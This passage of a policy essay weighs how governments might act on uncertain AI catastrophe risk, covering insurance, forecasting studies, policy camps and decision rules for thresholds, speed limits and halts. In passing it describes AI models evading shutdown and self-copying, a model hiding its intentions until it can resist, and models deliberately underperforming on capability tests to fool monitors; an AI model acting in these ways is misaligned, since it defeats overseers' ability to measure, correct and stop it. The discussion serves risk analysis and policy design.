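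A government guarantee can compensate victims even if nobody has estimated the risk of extreme losses, but it also removes the developer's incentive to prevent losses above its liability limit. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would restore that incentive by charging developers a compulsory fee based on their risk. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Honest experts can still be wrong, and their estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of 100 or more. For a possible loss of $1 trillion, an annual risk of 0.01% gives a fee of $100 million, and a risk of 1% gives $10 billion.

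### Whether a refusal to insure shows danger

In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that an insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to mention every risk. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the distinction between capacity and expertise is useful. Insurers lack capacity when a loss would be too large or would hit too many clients at once, and they lack expertise when they have no records or reliable models. Either problem can make them refuse a risk even if they consider it remote.

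In the past, insurers' willingness to cover a risk was a poor guide to its danger. Insurers refused to cover early nuclear plants, but later insured them profitably for decades. Before 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks that day cost them $32.5 billion.

Insurers' refusal to cover a technology is strong evidence of danger only if they would have been much less likely to refuse a safe one. Suppose they would refuse to cover AI catastrophes with 95% probability if the danger were high and 90% if it were low, because in both cases they have no data and many losses would occur at once. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was high should raise that estimate to only 10.5% after a refusal.

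A price would be more informative than a blanket exclusion, which treats careful and careless companies alike. The surcharges that American Nuclear Insurers sets after its inspections correlate with the regulator's reports on the same reactors. If an insurer inspected two AI developers and charged one three times as much as the other, that would be a reason to worry about the one charged more.

The refusals of 2025 and 2026 are therefore mainly evidence that insurers lack data and that losses could strike many clients at once. The risk of simultaneous losses is a weakness in the economy, whatever the probability of a catastrophe. Thousands of businesses depend on the same few models, and those whose policies now exclude AI would bear their own losses from a shared failure.

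## How the policy camps choose their account of the risk

Governments and AI companies cannot avoid judging the risk of an AI catastrophe, even if they cannot estimate it, because carrying on as before also implies a judgement. Yet people with much the same evidence have reached opposite judgements, perhaps because they read the evidence differently, held different views of the world before they thought about AI, or stand to gain from different policies.

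### Five camps and their divisions

| Camp | What a prominent member expects | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Amodei thinks developers can learn enough along the way to lower the risk | Capability thresholds and speed limits |
| Pause advocates | Häggström thinks no sign of the danger will arrive in time | An immediate stop |
| "Normal technology" school | Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify a probability of extinction | Resilience, without limits on development |
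| Opponents of new restrictions | Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years | No pause, so that careful developers keep their lead |
| Governments | The EU's Code of Practice assumes that companies can forecast their models' abilities | Thresholds and reporting duties |

Members of one camp can want the same policy for different reasons. Christiano's case for a pause, unlike Häggström's, depends on a near date. Among the companies, Anthropic reports that AI has sped up its research, whereas Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration. Among supporters of resilience, Kolt relies to some extent on anticipating particular dangers, while Narayanan and Kapoor try not to.

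Opponents of restrictions are divided too. Decker's argument depends on a forecast that the next few years will be safe, while Bach's depends on the claim that a world without advanced AI is more dangerous than one with it. Rao (2026), who wants rapid progress, supports a slower pace in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, on the grounds that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

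Governments differ over when to act. Through its Code, the EU asks companies for a forecast in advance. In June 2026, by contrast, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic had released them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

### An experiment in disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe recruiting 11 people concerned about AI, mainly safety researchers, and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant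 spent 31. Participants debated online and held regular one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

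The participants and organisers then looked for events before 2030 that might narrow it. They came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts, with longer forecasts on four. Everyone estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. The table gives the median answers to six of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (sceptics) | Chance (concerned) | Risk by 2100 if it happens (sceptics) | Risk by 2100 if it happens (concerned) |
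|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
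| American economic growth averages 4% a year | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% |
| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% | 0.1% | 21% |

The first question narrowed the gap between opponents the most, but closed only about 5% of it. In one typical pair, the concerned member started at 22.9% and the sceptic at 0.2%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the concerned member would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, widening the gap. If evaluators found nothing, the concerned member would come down to 19.4%. The pair's expected convergence therefore comes entirely from the possibility that no alarming evidence appears. Anyone who accepts Häggström's fog argument would reject inferring a lower risk from that result, because on that view the absence of a sign is little evidence of how close the edge is.

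Some concerned participants said they would worry *less* if evaluators found these abilities, because it would show that tests can catch a danger before it does harm. Their level of worry depended partly on how much warning they expected. The sceptics' case also relied on warning. The concerned group summarized it as the view that dangers would become apparent before they were critical, and that people would deal with them then.

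Several often-debated developments would not have changed the estimate of the median member of each group. These were faster economic growth, compulsory testing, a partisan split over AI, and AI systems that wrote review articles and bestselling apps. Many participants thought 4% growth was neither very surprising nor clearly connected to the risk.

Arithmetic partly explains the small effects. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because that chance alone would put today's estimate above 0.1%. Failing to find a decisive question therefore doesn't prove that the sceptics were stubborn.

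### Worldviews behind the numbers

The groups agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of a severely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

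Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to worldviews that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

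This is good evidence that prior views matter, but it comes from 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. The study did not test whether jobs or money influenced anyone's estimate.

The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. Neither group thought success would be strong evidence about the risk, but AI systems have since solved many such problems, which helped persuade Christiano that superintelligence may be near. He is one of the five researchers named in the second row of the table, and the concerned group would have been reassured if he and others had halved their estimates. By 2026 he was instead calling for a pause.

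People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on policy. One sceptic saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high". A measure that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would save, on average, 960,000 of the eight billion people alive today at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, and 160 million at the concerned group's 20%. Either figure justifies a cheap measure such as incident reporting. But by the earlier calculation, a ten-year halt has to lower the risk by about two to seven percentage points to make up for delayed cures, which is impossible for someone who puts the whole risk at 0.12%.

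### Later panels and their track record

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a larger, three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the spring of 2026, the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

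The final estimates in the 2023 experiment differed by a factor of more than 150, far more than that fivefold difference. The comparison is rough because the two studies define catastrophe differently, but it suggests that disagreement about the speed of progress explains only a small part of the gap. The panel's written reasons suggest another explanation, which is that forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protections before one killed so many people. Most of them expect a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

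Forecasts of AI progress have a poor track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared predictions from its 2022 tournament with later results on three AI benchmarks. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models went on to reach, while superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. The sceptics' assumption of slow change therefore did badly on AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions it could check, which included other subjects.

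Experts continued to underestimate progress. In late 2025 the median expert on the new panel predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the test had only 15 problems, so this was five correct answers. These errors are a reason to expect dangerous abilities earlier than the panel does, but they don't show that its estimates of catastrophe are too low, because those also depend on whether people could control such abilities.

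AI models now make these forecasts too. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in September 2026 four leading models had a median forecast of a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% for the experts. The models' individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models learned from what people have written about AI, so their forecasts are not an independent check on human opinion.

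### One uncertainty, opposite conclusions

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi and Häggström both work at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, and both start from how little anyone knows about superhuman AI. In a video that Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, transcribes, Hattiangadi calls predictions of such AI by 2030 "completely baseless". Her argument runs as follows:

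1. The predictions assume that machines will soon be able to build machines smarter than people.
2. Nobody can specify the operations this would take, since anyone who could would already have built one.
3. The assumption is therefore pure speculation, and speculation gives no rational basis for concern.

She sets aside other dangers, such as people using machines to do harm.

Häggström replies that the argument proves too much. Nobody knows exactly how to build any technology that does not yet exist, so the same reasoning would rule out concern about all of them, not just AI. It would also undermine forecasts of economic growth, which assume inventions that nobody has made. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, the 1939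 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons would have had no rational basis.

This defeats the third step, since people can have reason to prepare for something they don't yet know how to build. The second step is also doubtful for AI. Developers train a model without specifying the operations it will perform, so they can build systems they could not have described beforehand. A weaker version of her argument still holds. If nobody knows what superhuman AI requires, nobody should be confident that it will arrive by 2030. Szilard's success doesn't refute this, because a fair test would also count the technologies that experts expected but that never arrived.

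Häggström compares Hattiangadi's argument with a passage in Taleb's *The Black Swan*. Taleb argues that a Stone Age planner would have to foresee the wheel to predict the future well, but anyone who could foresee it would already know how to make one. He concludes that forecasters should be humble. Hattiangadi goes further and dismisses the concern about superintelligent AI. Häggström thinks that ignorance makes trial and error too dangerous, because a failure might leave nobody to learn from it. Hattiangadi and Häggström disagree about whether needless alarm or a catastrophe without preparation would be the worse mistake.

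### What each side stands to gain

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Karpf (2026) had made a similar charge in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that every part of the September proposal benefited Anthropic. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but argued that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

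Karpf's best example is the outside evaluators who would work inside each company. Anthropic had already committed to having them, so a legal requirement would mainly burden its rivals. Evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn may also end up applying for jobs there. Bank supervisors work similarly, but Karpf points out that the law places them in the banks and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection because it would let government agencies block a model.

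The speed limit is harder to explain by self-interest. Under the formula given earlier, a company whose new model doubles the speed of its research loses 30 days for every 60-day wait, while a rival that gains 20% loses 10 days. If Anthropic leads in automating research, its own rule would slow it down the most. A law that applies only to companies near the frontier would also spare small competitors, which regulatory capture usually harms.

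Others accuse Anthropic of doing too little. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called it "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, so they are unlikely to share one account of the risk. Amodei answers with his usual case for staying in the race, which is that Anthropic sets an example for its rivals and that it would be dangerous for authoritarian states to get ahead.

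These motives don't show whether an argument is sound. The AI Futures Project wants a pause, but anyone who doubts its estimate of how little time a 14-day wait would gain can examine the model behind it. Motive matters more when outsiders have to take someone's word, as with Anthropic's claim that it had to redact most of METR's best evidence. Only people who have seen that evidence can check the claim.

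Judging claims by the motives of the people who make them can also mislead. AI company leaders have a commercial reason to promise rapid progress, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who had no product to sell, had underestimated progress the most. Critics of the companies have interests too, since pause campaigners depend on donors who fear AI, and academics who have called the danger exaggerated have reputations to protect.

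### What changed minds in 2026

By late September AI risk seemed to have "gone mainstream", according to the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), after current and former Anthropic employees said they believed AI might wipe out humanity. METR's November study of Anthropic had more effect on people who already followed the subject, mostly by changing the dates in their forecasts. The AI Futures Project had described the feedback loop long before METR measured it, and the study only led the project to move its forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

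Mowshowitz thinks many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, since METR largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. They may have discounted the companies' statements as self-interested, then believed the same news from an outsider. That would be reasonable, but it meant they lost several months of warning.

Amodei changed his account of the risk as well as his dates, and the change in his account was apparently due to evidence. Anthropic's first safety policy was based on the trend framing. His call for a speed limit, which he made in response to faster research and the Hugging Face break-in, adds the dragon-king framing.

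Most experts had changed their views much less by the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete tasks that take people 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

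Those answers came before the Hugging Face break-in and METR's study of Anthropic, so they can't show whether either one changed the experts' minds. The break-in is the kind of real demonstration that the sceptics of 2023 had said would move them more than theory. But to meet the standard in their question, the models also had to be able to copy themselves and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Neither sceptics nor supporters of a pause have to change their views because of the attack, since sceptics can still regard it as an ordinary security failure and supporters can regard it as the start of something worse.

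## What each policy loses if its assumption is wrong

Governments have to choose policies before anyone knows which account of the risk is right, so it matters how much each policy still achieves if the danger arrives in a way its supporters did not expect.

### What each policy depends on

Supporters seldom state these assumptions themselves, so most of the entries below are inferences from how the policies work.

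| Policy | Assumption it cannot do without | Steady trend | Feedback loop | Sudden event | Cost of a false alarm | Sign that the assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Tests reveal the danger before safeguards are due | Strong | Weakens as growth outruns the buffer | Weak, unless the harm begins only after release | A delayed model and less trust in the next alarm | A model goes from far below a threshold to above it between two tests |
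| Loop monitoring | Someone who can act sees the feedback while it is still slow | Adds little | Strong | Weak | A needless slowdown in research | Progress speeds up and nobody can explain why |
| Speed limits | AI-assisted research drives the danger, and people learn during the wait | Modest | Strong | Weak, unless the wait exposes the fault | No alarm is needed, but every generation waits | A big jump comes from computing power or a human idea |
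| Halts | The halt holds, and people learn how to restart safely | Effective but expensive | Effective while everyone complies | Effective while it lasts | Years of lost benefits | Secret training, or years without progress on safety |
| Resilience | Enough survives to repair the rest | Good for recoverable harm | Defences may fall behind | Good for recoverable harm, little use against ruin | Low, because the defences have other uses | Repairs take longer than the gap between attacks |
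| Insurance and liability | Someone can price the loss and someone can pay it | Good for common losses | Prices lag behind the risk | Most of the loss has no cover | High premiums for safe developers | Claims arrive together and exceed the reserves |

Whether speed limits and halts reduce risk depends heavily on what safety researchers do with the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slower progress adds months of running risk and leaves the risk of each step unchanged, so the total can rise if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, cutting the computing power for capability research raises the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario by about 5 percentage points, and restricting researchers to models at least 21 months old raises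 it by 17. These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements, on which Gan built the scenario, and are not measurements.

If safety research is less productive than assumed, a fixed wait or pause still ends on schedule but leaves more risk, while a cap on risk causes a longer delay. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls a cap its best guess at the ideal regime, though one that needs more preparation. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and a company near the cap would have to slow down. In Gan's scenario, such a cap delays AI by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, by 25 months if it is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A regulator who promised both that cap and a delay of at most a year would have to be sure that safety research was at least 57% as productive as assumed, and nobody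 has measured its productivity. A cap is also harder to enforce than a fixed pause, because estimating risk is harder than checking a date.

### A worked comparison

Suppose ten more generations of AI models will appear, and each carries a 2% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The total risk is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. Suppose this total is the same in three possible worlds that differ only in the warning people get. In the first, dangerous abilities follow a steady trend; in the second, they come from a feedback loop; and in the third, the catastrophe happens without a usable warning sign.

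Suppose the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units, so the expected loss with no policy is 180. Each year of delay loses up to 7 units, by the earlier calculation about delayed cures, so a ten-year halt loses 70 at the upper figure. Suppose also that thresholds and loop monitoring each delay AI by a total of one year, a speed limit delays it by two, and resilience and insurance cost 1 unit each. The shares of risk that each policy removes are guesses based on the strengths and weaknesses in the first table.

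| Policy | Cost | Risk removed (trend / loop / sudden) | Loss: trend | Loss: loop | Loss: sudden | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0% | 180 | 180 | 180 | 119 |
| Thresholds | 7 | 70 / 30 / 5% | **61** | 133 | 178 | 47 |
| Loop monitoring | 7 | 10 / 50 / 5% | 169 | 97 | 178 | 108 |
| Speed limit | 14 | 20 / 60 / 10% | 158 | **86** | 176 | 97 |
| Ten-year halt | 70 | 60 / 60 / 60% | 142 | 142 | **142** | 81 |
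| Resilience | 1 | 10 / 10 / 10% | 163 | 163 | 163 | 102 |
| Insurance | 1 | 10 / 5 / 0% | 163 | 172 | 181 | 102 |

Each loss is the policy's cost plus the part of the 180 units that the policy fails to remove. A policy's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss in the same world, which is in bold. In the feedback world, for example, thresholds lose 133 units and a speed limit loses 86, the lowest, so the regret for thresholds is 47.

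Someone who thinks the three worlds equally likely should choose thresholds, with an average loss of 124, ahead of the speed limit at 140 and the halt at 142. If the only doubt is between a steady trend and a sudden event, the halt becomes the better choice once the probability $p$ of a sudden event is high enough that

$$61(1-p) + 178p > 142$$

which happens at 69%. Between a trend and a feedback loop, the speed limit overtakes thresholds when the loop is more than 67% likely. Someone sure that no steady trend exists should prefer the speed limit to the halt until a sudden event is 62% likely.

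These switching points depend as much on the harm from delay as on beliefs about warning. If AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, each year of delay does a quarter as much harm, and the halt becomes better than thresholds when a sudden event is only 29% likely. Two people can therefore agree on how a catastrophe would arise and still disagree about a halt because they expect different benefits from AI.

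The halt's loss also depends on how much people learn during it. If they learned nothing, the halt would only postpone the same ten generations, and its loss would be 250, far worse than having no policy. If they learned enough to remove 40% of the risk instead of 60%, the halt would do no better than thresholds even in the sudden world, and resilience would be the best single policy there.

The choice changes again for the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting experiment, who put the total risk at 0.12%. Their expected loss with no policy is only 1.2 units. None of the policies in the table would be worth its cost for reducing AI risk alone, though resilience might still be worthwhile because it also protects against other disasters.

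### Choosing without probabilities

All these comparisons require a probability for each world. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. The dispute over AI catastrophe involves all three problems, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in such cases.

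One of them, maximin, compares only the worst outcome of each policy. The halt never loses more than 142 units, and every other policy loses at least 163 somewhere, so a government following maximin would choose the halt. Another rule, minimax regret, looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. For a policy $a$ in world $w$ with loss $L$, regret is

$$R(a, w) = L(a, w) - \min_b L(b, w)$$

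A government following this rule would choose thresholds, whose largest regret is 47. The two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners of power stations and flood defences like minimax regret. The rule requires no probabilities, and a disaster that every option handles almost equally badly has little influence on the choice. Under maximin, a tiny improvement in the outcome of that disaster could determine the choice, even if it meant giving up large gains in other scenarios.

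Critics have known about a serious weakness in the rule since the 1950s. Its choice can depend on an option nobody adopts. Suppose someone proposes an automatic brake on AI research that costs 7 units and removes 90% of the risk in the feedback world but none in the other two. The lowest loss in the feedback world falls from 86 to 25, which raises the largest regret of thresholds from 47 to 108. The speed limit's largest regret stays at 97, and the brake's is 126. The government would switch from thresholds to the speed limit because of a proposal it rejects. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract can exploit this, and a lobbyist who wanted a speed limit could do the same. Comparing policies two at a time under this rule can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

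*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) defends the rule by arguing that this flaw never leads anyone to choose a dominated option, meaning one that another option matches in every world and beats in at least one. The speed limit in the example is not dominated, since no other policy matches it in every world. But this defense does little to help a regulator whose choice depends on which proposals happen to be under consideration.

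Avoiding probabilities does not remove the need for judgement either, since somebody still has to choose the worlds. If a fourth world were added in which a sudden catastrophe has a 60% chance instead of 18%, thresholds would lose 577 units there and the halt 310. That gap is large enough that minimax regret would now favour the halt, even if everyone thought the fourth world extremely unlikely. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

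Robust decision-making reduces this problem by using many more scenarios. Analysts start with a proposed policy and use a computer model to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, to find the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy and test it again, looking for a version that does reasonably well in most futures even if it is the best in none. In an early application to climate policy, researchers simulated 1,611 futures. A carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean technology did better than a tax alone, unless the obstacles to adopting new technology and the damage from climate change were small. People who disagreed about those conditions could at least see which beliefs their preferred policy depended on.

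However, analysts can test a policy only in futures their model can produce, so an event outside the model will still be a black swan to them after thousands of simulations. Their ranking of policies may also depend on how they define good performance. The model in the climate example at least had to reproduce fifty years of economic history, but no comparable record exists for AI systems that automate their own development.

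Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove in *Technology Speed Limits* that a certain kind of speed limit is robust in a narrower sense. In their model, a company knows at least as much as its regulator about whether a technology is harmful, but it may suffer less than society from the harm or gain more from success. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it were expanding the technology itself, given what it knows, and revises the limit as evidence arrives. No other rule gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however far its interests diverge in these ways. A company that stays below the limit does so because bad news may still arrive, and its caution also benefits society.

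This result supports speed limits when the regulator doesn't know what a company knows or wants, but the regulator still needs its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful, and a bad estimate produces a bad limit. The result also depends on the assumption that people can learn something by waiting. A fixed 60-day wait is cruder than the rule in the proof because it doesn't change with the evidence.

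### Measures that help under every framing

CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* compares proposals by their assumptions and advises policymakers to act on the assumptions that the proposals share. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, takes a similar approach to automated AI research. It looks for measures that are cheap, or useful in other ways, even if the automation and its dangers never arrive. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe these measures in detail in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They use "low-regret" informally and do not calculate regret for any of the measures.

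Some of the 23 measures depend on more assumptions than the label suggests. Several would tighten export controls to extend the American lead over China and gain time to manage the risks. A longer lead reduces the danger only if American developers use the extra time for safety work. If they use it to build stronger models sooner, the controls could increase the danger.

Outside access, incident reporting, security and a tested ability to stop are more likely to be useful whichever account is right, but each depends on some assumption about warning.

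Outside access helps most when warning signs precede a catastrophe. Fist and colleagues would place government staff inside frontier companies, where they could check test results against a trend and look for a strengthening feedback loop. They would see no special sign before a sudden event, but they could still check whether the company had contained its models and rehearsed for an emergency. Access is therefore useful in all three worlds, provided the staff examine preparations as well as forecasts.

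Incident reporting depends on small failures coming before large ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those that involve models used only inside the company. That is fast enough to help legislators see a trend, but it may be too slow for a feedback loop among agents, since more than 50 of OpenAI's agents joined the July message board within a few hours. Reporting does nothing if the first serious incident is itself the catastrophe. The case for it is still strong, because one unit in the worked example is equivalent to eight million lives, which far outweighs the effort of filling in forms.

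The value of securing model weights and research methods depends less on how the danger arises. Security slows the spread of a dangerous ability that developers saw coming, and it preserves the option of slowing down if a feedback loop accelerates. It can also hinder a misbehaving model from copying itself elsewhere. But security takes time to build, so it works only if the danger is far enough away, and it does not protect against a harmful model that a company has already released.

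Thresholds, loop monitoring, speed limits and halts all depend on someone being able to stop a model or a training run. A tested way to do this is therefore the most widely shared requirement, and the failure of OpenAI's kill switch in September shows why companies have to test it. Stopping a system works after a surprise if people notice the problem while they still have control. It fails if the system hides its intentions until it can resist, so even this measure requires some warning, though perhaps only minutes.

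Companies and governments also have to know what the others will do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that each company's policy is strong at controlling its own releases but weak once prevention has failed. In experiments on climate cooperation, players stopped contributing when they did not know the threshold for catastrophe, because each expected the others to hold back. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments file their planned responses to a shared list of scenarios. One scenario is a model that copies itself out of a company but cannot improve itself. Drills would then show which plans conflict or leave gaps.

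The registry would let people prepare without agreeing on probabilities, but someone would still have to write the scenarios. A filed plan is only a promise, and Anthropic's revisions show that a company can change its promises as the danger approaches. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

### Combining policies

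A government could adopt thresholds, a speed limit and resilience together, at a total cost of 22 units. If each policy removes its usual share of the risk the others leave, the combined losses are 61 in the trend world, 67 in the feedback world and 161 in the sudden world. The package does as well as thresholds alone where thresholds work best, and better than the speed limit alone where the speed limit works best. With the package available, a government unsure only whether to expect a trend or a sudden event would need to think the sudden event 81% likely, instead of 69%, before preferring the halt.

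This calculation assumes that the policies fail separately. If they all fail in the same cases, the package removes only as much risk as the best single policy, and the losses rise to 76, 94 and 184. In the sudden world, the government would do worse than with no policy, because it would pay for three policies but get little more protection than one provides.

A sudden gain in capability could make several protections fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven techniques for aligning AI systems and judged that extreme or sudden gains could make most of them fail. They did not study policies, but a sudden gain could also take a model past a threshold before anyone tested it and leave too little time to measure a feedback loop.

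Policies can also work in sequence. The Institute for Progress proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A company that passed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power into safety, defence or serving customers. The proposal combines the trend and dragon-king framings, since passing a threshold triggers a response to a feedback loop. It is also less disruptive than a standing halt, because research slows only after a company passes a threshold.

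The longer the pause, the more reliable the alarm has to be. Suppose a genuine alarm means a 10% chance of catastrophe, or 100 units of expected loss, and that stopping removes the danger. A one-year pause loses 7 units, so it is worthwhile if more than 7% of alarms are genuine. A ten-year halt loses 70 units, so more than 70% would have to be genuine. A graduated response that begins with a short pause can therefore be worthwhile even with many more false alarms, although Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules.

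A company can use a measurement of the feedback loop to decide how often to test. In the earlier example of a threshold six points away and safeguards that take three months to build, monthly tests were enough at 14 points a year. If the company learns that progress has risen to 21 points a year, the six points will take 3.4 months, so it has to test about every 13 days. If the rate has doubled to 28 points a year, more frequent tests are not enough and the company has to slow its research.

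This arrangement can fail if both alarms rely on the same measurement. A company might use one capability index to judge both how close a model is to a threshold and how fast progress is accelerating. If its models learned to score badly on purpose, or if the tests became so easy that they no longer distinguished the best models, the index would understate both. The company would then neither pause nor test more often, and the agreement between its two measures would look like confirmation that it didn't need to.

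Separate evidence makes such a failure less likely. Records of computing power don't depend on whether a model performs at its full ability in a test. Fist and colleagues say power meters at data centres might also reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. The technology is immature, and even by optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on verification. Fist and colleagues warn that, without better verification, slowing AI research could in practice mean pausing it, because governments would have no reliable way to allow some work and prevent the rest.
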